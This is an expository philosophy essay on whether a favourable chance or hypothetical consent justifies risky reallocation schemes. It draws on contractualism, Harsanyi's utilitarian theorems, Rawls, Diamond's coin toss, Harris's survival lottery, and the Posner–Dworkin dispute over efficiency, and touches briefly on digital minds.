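# Ex ante compensation and hypothetical consent to risky reallocation schemes

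## What a risky reallocation scheme is, and the question it raises

A reallocation scheme is a policy that moves resources some people now hold to other uses or other beings. Some of these schemes are risky because they give each person affected a good chance of ending up better off but a small chance of losing badly. Before anyone knows the outcome, everyone has a self-interested reason to welcome such a scheme. Afterwards, a few people have lost a great deal and can ask what justified it. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether the good chance those people once had is an adequate answer, and whether it helps to add that they would have agreed to the scheme if asked.

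Most of the literature deals with medicine and public safety. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, mentions higher speed limits, large construction works and air traffic, which impose small risks on so many people that they predictably harm some of them. Digital minds, meaning minds that run on computer hardware and have interests that matter morally, have made the question practical in a new area. Many of them could be super-beneficiaries, which Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, define as beings superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. Giving them and humans an equal basic income could quickly exhaust public funds. Shulman and Bostrom therefore look for a transition bargain, an arrangement made before a large change that fixes what each party will keep or receive after it. They ask whether terms that appeal to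 everyone beforehand may still be carried out once they hurt somebody. The philosophers of medicine and public risk did not write about digital minds, so applying their arguments to digital minds extends their work.

### A thousand people

An example invented for this report will serve throughout. A thousand people each have welfare 10. A scheme would raise 990 of them to 14 and lower the other ten to 1. Nobody can tell in advance who the ten will be, so each person faces a 99% chance of 14 and a 1% chance of 1.

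A person's *prospect* is the set of possible outcomes for that person, with the probability of each. Its expected utility is the sum of the outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, which here is 0.99 × 14 + 0.01 × 1 = 13.87. Without the scheme everyone has 10 for certain, so the scheme raises each person's expected utility by 3.87.

That figure already reflects any aversion to a small chance of ruin, if the welfare numbers are defined as in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve 2012). Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve derive utility from idealized preferences that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for consistent choice under risk. One option then has higher expected utility for a person exactly when that person, after calm deliberation and attending only to self-interest, would prefer it. (For a child, an ideally rational guardian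 does the deliberating.) On this definition, a person would be indifferent between 10 for certain and a gamble with a 9/13 chance (about 69%) of 14 and otherwise 1. The scheme offers a 99% chance of 14. If someone feared loss so much that they would reject the scheme on grounds of self-interest, different numbers would represent their welfare.

Shulman and Bostrom note that multiplying a person's utilities by a constant changes none of their choices, so a scale of this kind cannot show whether one person's unit is as large as another's. Comparing people therefore requires a further assumption. The assumption in this example is that a unit is worth the same to all thousand people.

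The scheme can be judged *ex ante*, by the chances each person faces before the outcome is known, or *ex post*, by how people actually end up. Under the ex ante Pareto principle, as Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve formulate it, an option should be chosen if it gives every person higher expected utility than every other option. The principle therefore requires the scheme when the only alternative is to leave things alone. The more familiar Pareto test does not support the scheme once ten people have dropped from 10 to 1, because that test requires a change to leave nobody worse off in the outcome.

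### Five versions of the scheme

The description so far doesn't specify how the ten come to lose. There are at least five possibilities, and before anything has happened, all of them give each person the same 1% risk and the same 13.87.

- (a) *One draw.* A single lottery picks exactly ten losers. It is certain that ten people will lose, though no particular person is certain to.
- (b) *Separate risks.* Each person runs a 1% risk that has no connection with anyone else's. Ten people lose on average, but the number varies, and there is a chance of about 1 in 23,000 (0.99 multiplied by itself a thousand times) that nobody does.
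- (c) *Hidden fact.* Ten people already have some feature, perhaps a gene, that guarantees they will lose. Nobody knows who they are, and the 1% measures only that ignorance.
- (d) *Shared fate.* One draw decides for everybody. With 99% probability all thousand rise to 14, and with 1% probability all thousand fall to 1. This is a correlated risk: all win or all lose.
- (e) *Names first.* A lottery picks ten names, and afterwards officials take those ten people's holdings.

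If prospects were all that mattered, these differences would be idle. Several of them seem not to be.

Steuwer points out that a vaccine's rare lethal side effect might come from a random mutation after the injection, which resembles the separate risks of (b), or from a genetic predisposition the patient has had since birth, which resembles the hidden fact of (c). The doctor sees the same small risk of death either way. Steuwer nonetheless thinks the cases differ morally, because someone killed by the mutation was unlucky and could have been fine, whereas someone with the predisposition was doomed from the moment the programme went ahead. In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) holds instead that it makes no moral difference whether a probability reflects real indeterminacy or only missing knowledge, and doubts that physical chances of the first sort exist.

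The difference between (a) and (b), whether a scheme is certain to produce losers or might produce none, looks less important. Steuwer observes that a guarantee of harm is easy to remove without changing anything morally important. If a coin toss will harm one person on heads and another on tails, the remote chance that the coin lands on its edge and harms nobody is enough to remove the guarantee. It would be strange if whether a policy is acceptable depended on that chance, or on 1 chance in 23,000.

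When everyone shares the same fate, the expected number of losers is still ten (1% of a thousand), but no one gains at anyone else's expense. Even Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, who argue against the ex ante Pareto principle, do not extend their argument to cases where everyone's outcomes are perfectly correlated. Perfect correlation removes one kind of objection to (d), but it does not make (d) safe, because the bad outcome leaves all thousand people at 1, with nobody better placed to help.

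A story about an Allied air base in the South Pacific during the Second World War illustrates the names-first version. Steuwer takes it from Anatol Rapoport, who could not vouch for its truth. Only one pilot in four could expect to survive the assigned missions. Under an alternative plan, half the pilots, chosen by lot, would fly planes with more bombs and too little fuel to return, and would certainly die. The other half would not have to fly such missions. Each pilot's chance of survival would have doubled, from 25% to 50%, but the base rejected the plan. Steuwer attributes the rejection to an objection to dooming people to certain death. This objection does not depend on knowing who they are, since Steuwer thinks the plan would be just as objectionable if neither the commanders nor the pilots knew which planes carried the bombs. The fairness of the lottery does not answer the objection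 either, because the draw has already settled which pilots will die by the time they are ordered to fly. Officials who collect the holdings of the ten are in a similar position, since the draw has already settled who will lose.

### Complaints before and after

Much of the dispute uses the vocabulary of contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's view that an act is right only if it follows from principles no one could reasonably reject. To apply it, contractualists consider each person's complaint against an option, which is that person's own objection, measured by how much worse off the option leaves them than the alternative would. As a first approximation, they then choose the option whose strongest single complaint is smallest, without adding complaints together. Adding up different people's gains or losses, so that many small ones can outweigh one large one, is *aggregation*. Rüger illustrates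 it with a choice between saving Ann from a terminal illness and sparing other people a mild headache. A utilitarian, who aggregates without limit, has to let Ann die if there are enough headaches, while a contractualist saves her however many there are.

This test gives opposite answers about the scheme depending on when one measures the complaints. Ex post, a loser has 1 and would otherwise have had 10, so the complaint is 9. The comparison is with 10 rather than the winners' 14 because everyone would have 10 without the scheme, and nobody was ever offered a guaranteed place among the winners. If the scheme does not go ahead, each person who would have won has a complaint of 4. Since the loser's complaint is larger, the scheme should be rejected on the ex post measure, even though 990 people would win and only ten would lose.

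Ex ante contractualists measure complaints by people's prospects instead. On the rule Rüger sets out, a complaint against a risk is the complaint against the certain harm, discounted by the improbability of the harm. A 1% risk of losing 9 therefore counts as a loss of 0.09, and a 99% chance of gaining 4 counts as a gain of 3.96, which leaves each person with an expected gain of 3.87. So nobody has an ex ante complaint against the scheme as a whole, and everybody has one against refusing it. Utilitarians also approve, because the winners gain 3,960 units in total and the losers lose 90. But ex ante contractualists reach their verdict without adding gains and losses across people. This is a large part of the view's attraction, and it is why Johann Frick could defend the view as a way of staying true to contractualism.

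Ex post contractualists do not discount complaints by the probability of harm. They measure complaints by the outcomes people will suffer, even if it is not known who those people are. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen 2019) retells a case by Sophia Reibetanz Moreau that shows why. A hundred labourers are about to work a field containing one unexploded mine, and one of them is sure to hit it. A villager with a detector could remove the mine but would catch pneumonia, which is a tenth as bad as the labourer's injury would be. Each labourer has a 1% risk of injury, and so an ex ante complaint worth a tenth of the villager's. By that measure the villager may leave the mine there, which seems clearly wrong. We know that someone will be badly hurt, and not knowing who seems a poor reason to divide the weight of the injury by a hundred.

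The mine differs from the scheme, however, because the villager who benefits from staying in bed runs none of the risk, while in the scheme everyone who might lose also stands to gain. Someone could count the labourer's injury in full against the villager's pneumonia and still believe that a person's small risk is outweighed by their own much larger chance of benefit. The mine is therefore a strong objection to discounting as a general rule for conflicts between people, but a weaker one to the ex ante Pareto principle. The matter remains open. *Contractualism and Risk*, a 2025 survey by Rüger, still presents the ex ante and ex post approaches as the two main opposing ones, with objections to each.

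One defence of the scheme is that the losers were already compensated for their losses by the favourable chance they received in advance. This is called *ex ante compensation*, whereas *ex post compensation* goes to people who have in fact lost. If welfare could pass from person to person without waste, ex post compensation would take only about 0.09 from each winner to bring all ten losers back to 10. A defender of the scheme who rejects even that is relying very heavily on the value of the chance. Ex post compensation is sometimes impossible, though, because the dead cannot receive it, and if a shared draw goes badly there are no winners to provide it.

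### Consent, hypothetical consent and expected interest

Suppose officials carry out the scheme and one of the ten people objects. They might reply that she agreed to it, that she would have agreed to it, or that it was a good bet for her. When a prospect improves from 10 to 13.87, it is easy to treat these replies as interchangeable, but they are different claims, and some answer her objection better than others.

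Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, describes actual consent as the exercise of a normative power: an owner who lets a neighbour use her property makes that use permissible, and no further argument is normally needed. The power has its effect only when someone exercises it. If two losers had identical prospects but only one signed up for the scheme, only that one has given up an objection. We are not told that anyone in the example signed up.

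Hypothetical consent is agreement that a person did not give but would have given under stated conditions. It sometimes seems to matter a good deal, as in Enoch's leading case of an unconscious patient who needs a blood transfusion and would accept it if awake. In another case, a bystander restrains someone who is about to step onto a dangerous bridge and who refuses help but would welcome it if she knew the state of the bridge. The relevant condition is being awake in the first case and being informed in the second, and a claim about what someone would have agreed to means little until the condition is specified. The choice of condition can also change whether everyone would agree to the reallocation scheme. If a hidden fact already fixes who will lose, as in (c), all thousand people would agree in ignorance, but ten would refuse if they knew everything about themselves. Steuwer gives no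 weight to hypothetical consent that depends on missing information like this. If the risks are separate and truly random, as in (b) on one reading, there is no hidden fact, and even a perfectly informed person would take the gamble.

The third reply appeals to people's interests rather than their will. In *The Original Position* (1973), the legal philosopher Dworkin distinguishes antecedent from actual interest. It is in a gambler's antecedent interest to bet on the horse that offers the best odds, even if it loses, and in the gambler's actual interest to bet on the horse that wins, however silly the bet looked at the time. The scheme is in the antecedent interest of all thousand people. In versions (a), (c) and (e), it is in the actual interest of exactly 990.

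A person can also refuse a bet that is in her interest. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's measure of utility covers only self-interest, so a woman might stand to gain 3.87 in expectation and still refuse, perhaps because the land at stake was her grandmother's or because she thinks officials shouldn't gamble with it. She does not consent, and would not have consented if asked, even though the bet was good for her.

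If people would have agreed *only* because the bet was good, it is hard to see what their hypothetical agreement adds. As Enoch sets out the worry, if hypothetical consent makes an act permissible, and the person would have consented for certain reasons, then those reasons seem to make the act permissible on their own. Enoch thinks hypothetical consent can survive this objection in some cases, where it reflects a person's deep commitments. But in the example we know only that the thousand people have 10 and could expect 13.87, not that they have any such commitments, so telling a loser that she would have agreed tells her only that the bet was good.

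## 1953 to 1975: agreement before the outcome is known

Someone who defends the scheme because it was a good bet for everyone still has to explain why good bets should decide what a society does. The economist John Harsanyi gave two arguments that bear on this, in 1953 and 1955. Both lead to the utilitarian view that the better option is the one with the larger total of individual utility. Harsanyi tried to prove that individual utilities should be added up, which Mill, Sidgwick and Hare had taken for granted in their arguments for utilitarianism, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) point out in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*.

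### An equal chance of being anyone

In 1953 Harsanyi imagined an observer who ranks social arrangements while having an equal chance of ending up as any member of the society. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk reconstruct his argument by assuming that one arrangement is morally at least as good as another exactly when this observer would like it at least as much. They also assume that the observer is rational, meaning that the observer maximizes expected utility, and sympathetic. When imagining life as Ann, a sympathetic observer adopts her tastes and other traits, and so ranks her possible outcomes as she would. In a society of two, an arrangement that gives Ann utility *a* and Bob utility *b* is then a fifty-fifty gamble worth ½*a* + ½*b* to the observer. With more people, the observer's expected utility is everyone's average utility, and if the population size is fixed, the arrangement with the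 highest average also has the highest total.

An observer considering the scheme for a thousand people faces the same prospect as each of them really does, worth 13.87, and so approves. But the observer's ignorance is imaginary, so it remains even when the people learn who will lose. Suppose officials publish the names of the ten losers before anyone decides. The ten would refuse, since they have nothing to gain. The observer still doesn't know whose life to expect, so the prospect is still worth 13.87 and the observer approves. The equal-chance argument would therefore justify taking from ten identified people who never had a chance of winning anything.

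### The theorem of 1955

Harsanyi's later argument needs no imaginary observer. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's version starts from a slightly stronger form of ex ante Pareto, on which a prospect that is at least as good for everyone is at least as good overall, and is better overall if it is also better for someone. It also assumes that each person's own good and the overall moral ranking both obey the axioms of expected utility theory. Under one of those axioms, *independence*, if one prospect is better than another, mixing the same chance of some third prospect into both doesn't change which is better. Together, these premises imply that the moral ranking is a weighted sum of individual utilities.

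A case with two people shows why. Measure Ann's and Bob's utility from 0 to 1, write V(*a*, *b*) for the moral value of an outcome in which Ann has *a* and Bob has *b*, and set V(0, 0) at 0. Now compare two coin tosses:

- *Together.* Heads gives Ann *a* and Bob *b*. Tails gives both of them 0.
- *Apart.* Heads gives Ann *a* and Bob 0. Tails gives Ann 0 and Bob *b*.

Ann has a half chance of *a* in either toss, and Bob has a half chance of *b*, so ex ante Pareto makes the two tosses equally good. Since the moral ranking also follows expected utility, ½V(*a*, *b*) = ½V(*a*, 0) + ½V(0, *b*), and therefore V(*a*, *b*) = V(*a*, 0) + V(0, *b*). When a choice affects only Ann, ex ante Pareto makes the moral ranking match Ann's own, so V(*a*, 0) is *a* multiplied by a constant, which is Ann's weight. The same is true of Bob, so V(*a*, *b*) = (Ann's weight × *a*) + (Bob's weight × *b*).

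Those weights could still favour Ann. If it makes sense to compare levels of well-being between people, this is ruled out by a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level.

Equal weights leave no room for extra concern for the worse off. Suppose, on a longer utility scale, that we can either give Ann and Bob 4 each or give one of them 9 and the other nothing. If we toss a fair coin for the 9, each has an expected utility of 4.5, so ex ante Pareto favours the toss over 4 each. Impartiality implies that it doesn't matter morally who gets the 9, so expected utility theory makes the toss exactly as good as giving the 9 to Ann. Giving Ann 9 and Bob nothing is therefore better than giving them 4 each, even without a toss, although many people would choose 4 each.

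The same steps apply to the thousand people. Drawing ten losers by lot gives everyone better prospects than leaving things alone. By impartiality, all the outcomes the draw could produce are equally good, so the draw is as good as any one of them. Taking from ten people chosen by name is therefore better than leaving things alone. On Harsanyi's premises, the losers' good prospects before the draw do not compensate them for their loss, because the loss would have been justified without those prospects.

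Amartya Sen objected that the utilities in the theorem need not measure amounts of well-being, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree. If utility were the square root of well-being, two people with 5 units each would have a total utility of about 4.47, while one with 10 and one with nothing would have about 3.16, so adding up utility would favour equality. This is a form of prioritarianism, the view that a gain matters more the worse off its recipient is. But each person with this utility function would also prefer 5 units for certain to a coin toss between 10 and nothing. Under the theorem, a society is therefore exactly as averse to inequality as people are to risk in their own lives. In the example of the thousand, the welfare numbers already include that aversion, so a loser's fall from 10 to 1 counts as a loss of 9, with no further adjustment.

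### Rawls and the separateness of persons

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), Harsanyi pointed out that he had used the idea of choosing in ignorance of one's place before the philosopher John Rawls did in 1957. In Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), people choose principles for their society behind a "veil of ignorance", where they don't know their social position or even their own conception of the good. They follow the *maximin* rule, choosing the option whose worst outcome is best, whereas Harsanyi's observer maximizes expected utility. Under maximin they would reject the scheme, because its worst outcome is 1 and the alternative guarantees 10. They would reject it even if only one person in a million stood to lose.

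Harsanyi thought it was irrational to ignore probabilities in this way. In his example, someone in New York must choose between a tedious, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. Because the flight might crash, anyone following maximin would have to turn down the Chicago job, however small the risk. Someone who always followed the rule could never cross a street. Harsanyi also thought it was morally wrong to give absolute priority to the worst off. In another example, two patients have pneumonia, but there is only enough antibiotic to treat one of them. The first is otherwise healthy, while the second has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Under Rawls's principle, the cancer patient should get the drug, but Harsanyi thought it was common sense to give it to the patient who would recover.

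The antibiotic case is less damaging than it looks, because Rawls proposed the principle for a society's basic institutions, not for decisions about treating individual patients. The objection to maximin as a rule for individual choice is harder to answer. But someone can reject maximin and still think that a loss of 9 should count for more than its share of the total.

Rawls defended priority for the worst off partly by appealing to Kant's principle that people should never treat one another merely as means. Harsanyi answered that this principle naturally concerns using someone's body or abilities. He added that even applying it to the unauthorized use of someone's property would be a stretch, and that a patient who goes without the antibiotic never owned the drug. This is a good answer in the antibiotic case, but it is weaker for a reallocation scheme, which takes resources that people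 already hold.

Rawls also argued, independently of maximin, that utilitarianism extends to a whole society the way one person chooses for a single life, and so fails to take seriously the distinction between persons. Thomas Nagel had argued along similar lines in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). Someone who gives up one satisfaction for a greater one later is compensated within the same life, but a person whose happiness we sacrifice for somebody else's is not. Harsanyi's observer can accept a 1% risk of 1 for the sake of a 99% chance of 14 because only one life is at stake. When a society acts on the observer's choice, ten people end up with 1 so that 990 others can have 14.

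This objection to the observer seems right, but it does not by itself answer the theorem, which does not involve an observer. Anyone persuaded by the separateness of persons still has to say which premise of the theorem is false. The objection also does not clearly condemn the original scheme, in which each of the thousand people weighs their own chance of gaining against a risk to their own life.

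### Diamond's coin toss

The economist Peter Diamond identified a premise to reject. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, considered a choice between simply giving a benefit to one of two people and tossing a coin for it. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, sets out the example with these numbers:

| Option | If heads | If tails | Ann's expected utility | Bob's expected utility |
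|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to Ann | Ann 4, Bob 0 | Ann 4, Bob 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Toss the coin | Ann 4, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 4 | 2 | 2 |

The total is 4 whatever happens, so Harsanyi has to treat the options as equally good. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Bob a fair chance. He was objecting to independence, as applied to the moral ranking, which implies that if giving the benefit to Ann and giving it to Bob are equally good, a mixture of the two can be no better than either. His objection does not challenge ex ante Pareto, because the toss is worse for Ann and better for Bob, and that principle does not rank options when people's interests conflict.

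Others showed how a theory might do without the axiom. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, proved a variant of Harsanyi's theorem with axioms that allow a concern for fair chances. Social welfare is then a quadratic function of individual utilities that favours evenness. A simple example is the product of two people's expected utilities, which is 4 × 0 = 0 if Ann gets the benefit outright and 2 × 2 = 4 if a toss decides who gets it.

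A view of this kind can explain why drawing ten losers by lot might be acceptable when picking them by name is not. On such a view, unlike Harsanyi's, the chance itself is part of the justification. A drawback appears in Fleurbaey's example of a change in the climate that will either help the high latitudes and hurt the low ones or do the reverse. Everyone knows that the final distribution will be much worse than without the change in either case. Yet if each person's expected utility stays the same, a view based only on the distribution of prospects implies that the change is harmless. The scheme has the same structure for anyone who thinks that 990 people at 14 and ten at 1 is worse than everyone at 10, since such a person could approve the draw while knowing for certain that they would consider the result worse.

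Fleurbaey reports John Broome's suggestion that fairness belongs in the utilities, which makes it possible to keep Harsanyi's axioms and still prefer the toss. If Bob benefits from having had a fair chance, then losing a toss is better for him than being passed over, and the table omits that benefit. This fits the idea that a favourable chance compensates people in advance, but it does not show that the chance is worth much. A fair toss might be adequate consolation for missing a windfall but not for a fall from 10 to 1.

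*A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2020) describes two ways to allow for fairness in Harsanyi's framework. Diamond's approach relaxes the expected utility requirement for society to protect fairness in prospects. The other approach, which Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve take when they reject ex ante Pareto, weakens the Pareto principle to protect fairness in outcomes.

### After the coin has landed

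Diamond's view also raises a puzzle about timing. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, described a mother with one indivisible treat and two children, Abby and Ben. She would rather toss a coin than choose a child herself. Abby wins the toss, but Ben points out that the mother still has one treat and two children, so by her own standards another toss would be better than giving the treat to Abby. If Ben's reasoning were sound, she would have to keep tossing forever.

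The mother replies that Ben has had his chance. Fleurbaey notes a similar reply by Epstein and Segal, who compute expected utilities only at the relevant time, so that one toss is enough. This seems sensible in the mother's case, but it requires a reason why the moment before the toss is the one that counts. Frick's later test for schemes carried out in stages is relevant to the same question. The mother also has the excuse that she can't avoid disappointing one of the children. The officials running the scheme lack this excuse, because they could have left everyone at 10 and can still use some of the winners' gains to help the losers.

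Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020), in *When Fair Isn't Fair*, tested whether people stand by the mother's answer, using experiments with 702 subjects at the University of California, San Diego. In each task, a subject divided ten lottery tickets between two poor Kenyan families, A and B, after a computer had divided ten others. The family with the winning ticket would receive $10. If the computer had given eight tickets to A and two to B, a subject could equalize the families' chances by giving two to A and eight to B. In most initial choices, subjects equalized the chances.

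Some subjects then learned unexpectedly that the winning ticket was among the ten they had handed out, and they could divide those ten again. The computer's tickets were now worthless, so B had an 80% chance of winning. In a group of 71 who had seen only the first kind of decision, subjects revised 68.3% of their choices, most often to five tickets each. Across the four main groups (239 people), the most common pattern, at 44.3% of cases, was to equalize chances at the start and again after the news. Subjects made the equalizing choice and kept it in only 17.2% of cases.

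The second equalization undoes the first. Suppose A holds all ten of the computer's tickets and the subject gives the other ten to B, so each family has a 50% chance. If the subject always splits those ten evenly after learning that one of them has won, A wins 50% of the time through the computer's tickets and another 25% through the new split, for a total of 75%.

One explanation is that people lapse from a plan they would like to keep, in which case they should welcome a way to bind themselves. When Andreoni and colleagues offered 72 subjects the option of giving up the second decision, the subjects took it 40.6% of the time, insisted on keeping the second decision 30.2% of the time, and otherwise didn't mind. But the subjects most eager to be bound had never revised anything. Those who had switched from one kind of equality to the other at both earlier opportunities chose to be bound only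 17% of the time. Another 46 subjects had to say in advance what should happen if one of their tickets won, and 57% of those plans called for an even split. Most switchers therefore seem to follow a simple rule of giving equal chances to whoever has an equal claim at the time of acting. Several wrote, when asked to explain their revisions, that they had used the same reasoning as before.

The subjects had nothing of their own at stake, and neither family stood to lose what it already had. A rule's popularity also doesn't make it correct. Still, the results are evidence against assuming that people who find a gamble fair beforehand will regard its result as settled. Andreoni and colleagues expect the same in politics. A society might think it fair to offer everyone insurance at a fair price while they are healthy, and later require insurers to cheaply cover people who declined it and then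 fell ill. Citizens who approved the draw of ten might vote to help the ten, and would see no inconsistency in doing both.

### The survival lottery

In *The Survival Lottery* (1975), Harris imagined that surgeons had perfected organ transplants. Two dying patients, Y and Z, one of whom needs a heart and the other lungs, propose giving everyone a lottery number. Whenever doctors could save two or more people with transplants but had no organs, a computer would pick a healthy person at random, and doctors would kill that person and distribute the organs.

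The lottery could be in everyone's interest. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 people in every thousand will die for lack of an organ, that everyone runs the same risk, and that one donor saves two patients. Without the lottery, each person has a 2% chance of dying. With it, doctors kill ten people to save the 20, so the chance falls to 1%. If no other available option is better for everyone, ex ante Pareto requires the lottery.

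Harris answered a series of objections on behalf of Y and Z. He argued that people need not live in terror of being selected, because the risk could be smaller than the risk of dying on the roads, which most people tolerate calmly. Someone who could change who lives and chooses not to has also decided who lives, so refusing to intervene is playing God too. Simply asserting that killing is worse than letting die doesn't answer Y and Z, who dispute that claim. It would also be unfair to confine the draw to people who are already dying. Once the lottery exists, Y and Z are no more doomed than anyone else, and singling them out as donors would treat their lives as worth less.

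Harris thought the right of self-defence was the most promising objection, though an odd one to raise against a scheme that makes everyone safer. Y and Z reply that they have a right to defend themselves too. Another objection, which J. G. Hanink pressed in 1976 (as Harris 1978 records), is that the doctors would intend the donor's death, whereas nobody intends the deaths of Y and Z. Harris's original answer was that Y and Z want only the organs and would gladly accept artificial ones. This is the least convincing of the replies, because surgeons who remove a healthy person's heart cannot plausibly describe the death as a side effect.

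Peter Singer's *Utility and the Survival Lottery* (1977) questions instead whether the odds would improve. Someone who likes rich food could eat freely, knowing that a healthier person's heart was available. Living carefully would no longer lengthen a person's expected life, and might even make them more likely to be selected as a donor, because damaged organs are of little use. Harris had excluded patients who brought their illness on themselves, but admitted it would often be agonizingly difficult to tell who they were. If enough people stopped looking after themselves, the lottery might not be in everyone's interest.

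Most people would reject the lottery even if it did improve everyone's prospects, probably because the risk is no longer low when the doctors act. They face a particular healthy person who will live if they do nothing and die if they proceed. That person did have a chance to benefit from the lottery, but this seems far from enough to justify killing them. Harsanyi's narrow reading of Kant fits this reaction, because the doctors use the donor's body for the good of others. A scheme that takes only property does not use anyone's body, so someone can reject the lottery and accept the scheme. But they then need to defend the scheme with more than the fact that it improves everyone's prospects, since the lottery would do that too.

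Harris conceded that opponents of the lottery might be able to answer Y and Z only by relying on moral intuition. He wondered whether we would still trust that intuition if we met a society where the lottery operated, saved many lives and "was accepted by all". But people in such a society would have accepted the risk for themselves, which Y and Z's neighbours have not done.

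## 1973 to 1990: whether imagined consent or a good chance counts as payment

Rawls derived his principles of justice from a hypothetical agreement. In 1973 Dworkin asked why such an agreement should count for anything. The question arose again in 1980, when the legal scholar Richard Posner argued that many people who suffer losses under the law and receive nothing afterwards were compensated in advance.

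### A contract nobody made

An actual contract is a reason to enforce its terms, separate from anyone's reasons for signing it. If someone signs because they have miscalculated their own interest, their signature is still a strong reason to hold them to the bargain. A hypothetical contract provides no such separate reason. In Dworkin's words, it "is no contract at all", although the reasons people would have had for signing may themselves be good reasons to enforce the terms.

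In Dworkin's example, poker players discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is one card short. One player wants to throw the hand in, but another refuses because she knows she is about to win. Perhaps she would have accepted a rule requiring this if someone had proposed it before the game, but pointing that out only emphasizes that throwing the hand in is fair and sensible. If she can answer that claim, she has nothing further to answer. And if she would have agreed only because the other player insisted and she badly wanted a game, her hypothetical agreement isn't even a sign that the rule is fair, and she was just lucky that nobody proposed it.

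The timing of hypothetical consent also matters. Suppose the owner of a painting doesn't know its value on Monday and would sell it for $100, but learns on Tuesday that it is valuable. It would be unfair for a court to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have done so on Monday. Dworkin contrasts this with a doctor who gives blood to an unconscious man. If the man would have agreed at that time and in those circumstances, he has lost nothing by not being asked, even if a later religious conversion leads him to condemn the doctor.

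Officials who carry out the thousand-person scheme before anyone knows who will lose are in some respects like the doctor, since most people might well agree at that point. But the thousand people are awake, so the officials could ask them. Officials who act once the losers are known have only the same argument as the man who wants the painting on Wednesday, that the losers would have agreed earlier.

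Dworkin accepted that if Rawls's principles were in everyone's interest, that would be a sound argument for their fairness. But he objected that the veil of ignorance shows only what would be in the interest of people who know much less than we do. Someone who knows her own talents may do better under less cautious principles. If Rawls's defenders reply that the veil only stops people from bargaining for unfair advantages, their argument rests on the unfairness of those advantages and doesn't need the veil.

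This criticism is weaker against the scheme than against Rawls. Before the draw, the thousand people really do not know who will lose, so nobody has to imagine lacking knowledge they have.

### Posner's lottery ticket

Posner thought that judges should choose the legal rules that maximize society's wealth, measured by what people are willing to pay for things. In practice this is close to the *Kaldor–Hicks test*, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. A change passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they pay anything. As the economists Glick and Lozada point out, courts cannot use the ordinary Pareto test, because their decisions always produce losers. Kaldor–Hicks avoids that problem, but losers can object that compensation they never receive does not help them.

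Posner (1980), in *The Ethical and Political Basis of the Efficiency Norm*, answered by appealing to consent. If you buy a lottery ticket without fraud or duress and it loses, you have consented to the loss. Posner thought many business losses were similar. An entrepreneur whose rival invents a better product may be ruined and receive nothing, but the expected profits that drew the entrepreneur into the business were high enough to cover that risk. The entrepreneur was therefore compensated ex ante and, in Posner's view, had also consented to the loss.

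Posner extended the argument to rules of accident liability. Under *strict liability*, a driver who injures someone must pay even if they drove carefully. Under a *negligence* rule, only careless drivers pay, so the victim of a careful driver gets nothing. Posner supposed that negligence might be the cheaper system. To use invented figures, strict liability might cost each driver $500 a year in liability insurance, while negligence costs $300 for liability insurance plus $150 for insurance against injury by a careful driver. Everyone then has the same protection for $50 less. A driver who skips the $150 policy and is injured by a careful driver still had the benefit of lower costs.

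Asking every driver for consent would be far too expensive, so Posner proposed asking whether they would have agreed if reaching an agreement cost nothing. The argument concerns real drivers who don't know whether they will have an accident, so it avoids the artificial ignorance of Rawls's veil and Harsanyi's impartial observer.

The lottery ticket is nevertheless a poor model for ex ante compensation. Most tickets are bad bets: a $2 ticket might be worth $1 on average. A buyer who loses therefore never had a favourable chance to compensate her for the loss. She has no complaint because she chose to buy the ticket. In *The Assumption of Risk Argument*, the legal theorist Katz (1990) starts from the observation that someone who loses a lottery wouldn't dream of complaining, and asks why people who have taken other risks feel entitled to complain. Part of the answer must be that the ticket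 buyer could have kept her money and could lose no more than the price. If officials enter someone's savings in a draw, that person has neither protection, even if the draw is a much better bet.

The accident example is more persuasive, partly because every driver gets the $50, including those who later have accidents, and anyone can buy the $150 policy. In the scheme, the ten losers never receive anything. They drop from 10 to 1, having had only a 99% chance of doing better. Calling that chance compensation assumes that a failed gamble can justify a loss in the same way as money the loser actually received. The scheme also has no insurance, although the winners could easily fund it.

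Posner's argument also works only if everyone has good prospects, and the Kaldor–Hicks test doesn't guarantee that. The accident example works because everyone in it drives. A pedestrian who never drives gains nothing from cheaper liability insurance and still risks an accident. Suppose, similarly, that all ten losers in the scheme will come from a known group of twenty. The other 980 are then certain to rise to 14, while each of the twenty has an even chance of 14 or 1, which is worth 7.5, less than the 10 they already have. The scheme is a bad bet for those twenty, but the totals haven't changed, so it still passes Kaldor–Hicks if we treat welfare as money.

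One traditional reply, which goes back to Hicks, is that people who lose from one efficient change will probably gain from others. This can be right when the stakes are small and the changes are numerous. Suppose a person faces a hundred unrelated legal changes, each with an even chance of bringing her $30 or costing her $20. She has less than a 2% chance of losing money overall. But she has to be able to withstand the early losses to benefit from the later gains. The reply therefore doesn't apply to a single draw that takes most of what someone has, or to a transition that happens only once.

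### Having an interest in a rule

Dworkin (1980), in *Why Efficiency?*, replied that Posner had confused interest with consent. A driver's interest in the negligence rule gives her a reason to accept it, but doesn't show that she has. If she never accepted it, Posner can appeal only to hypothetical consent, which Dworkin had already argued is no reason for enforcing anything.

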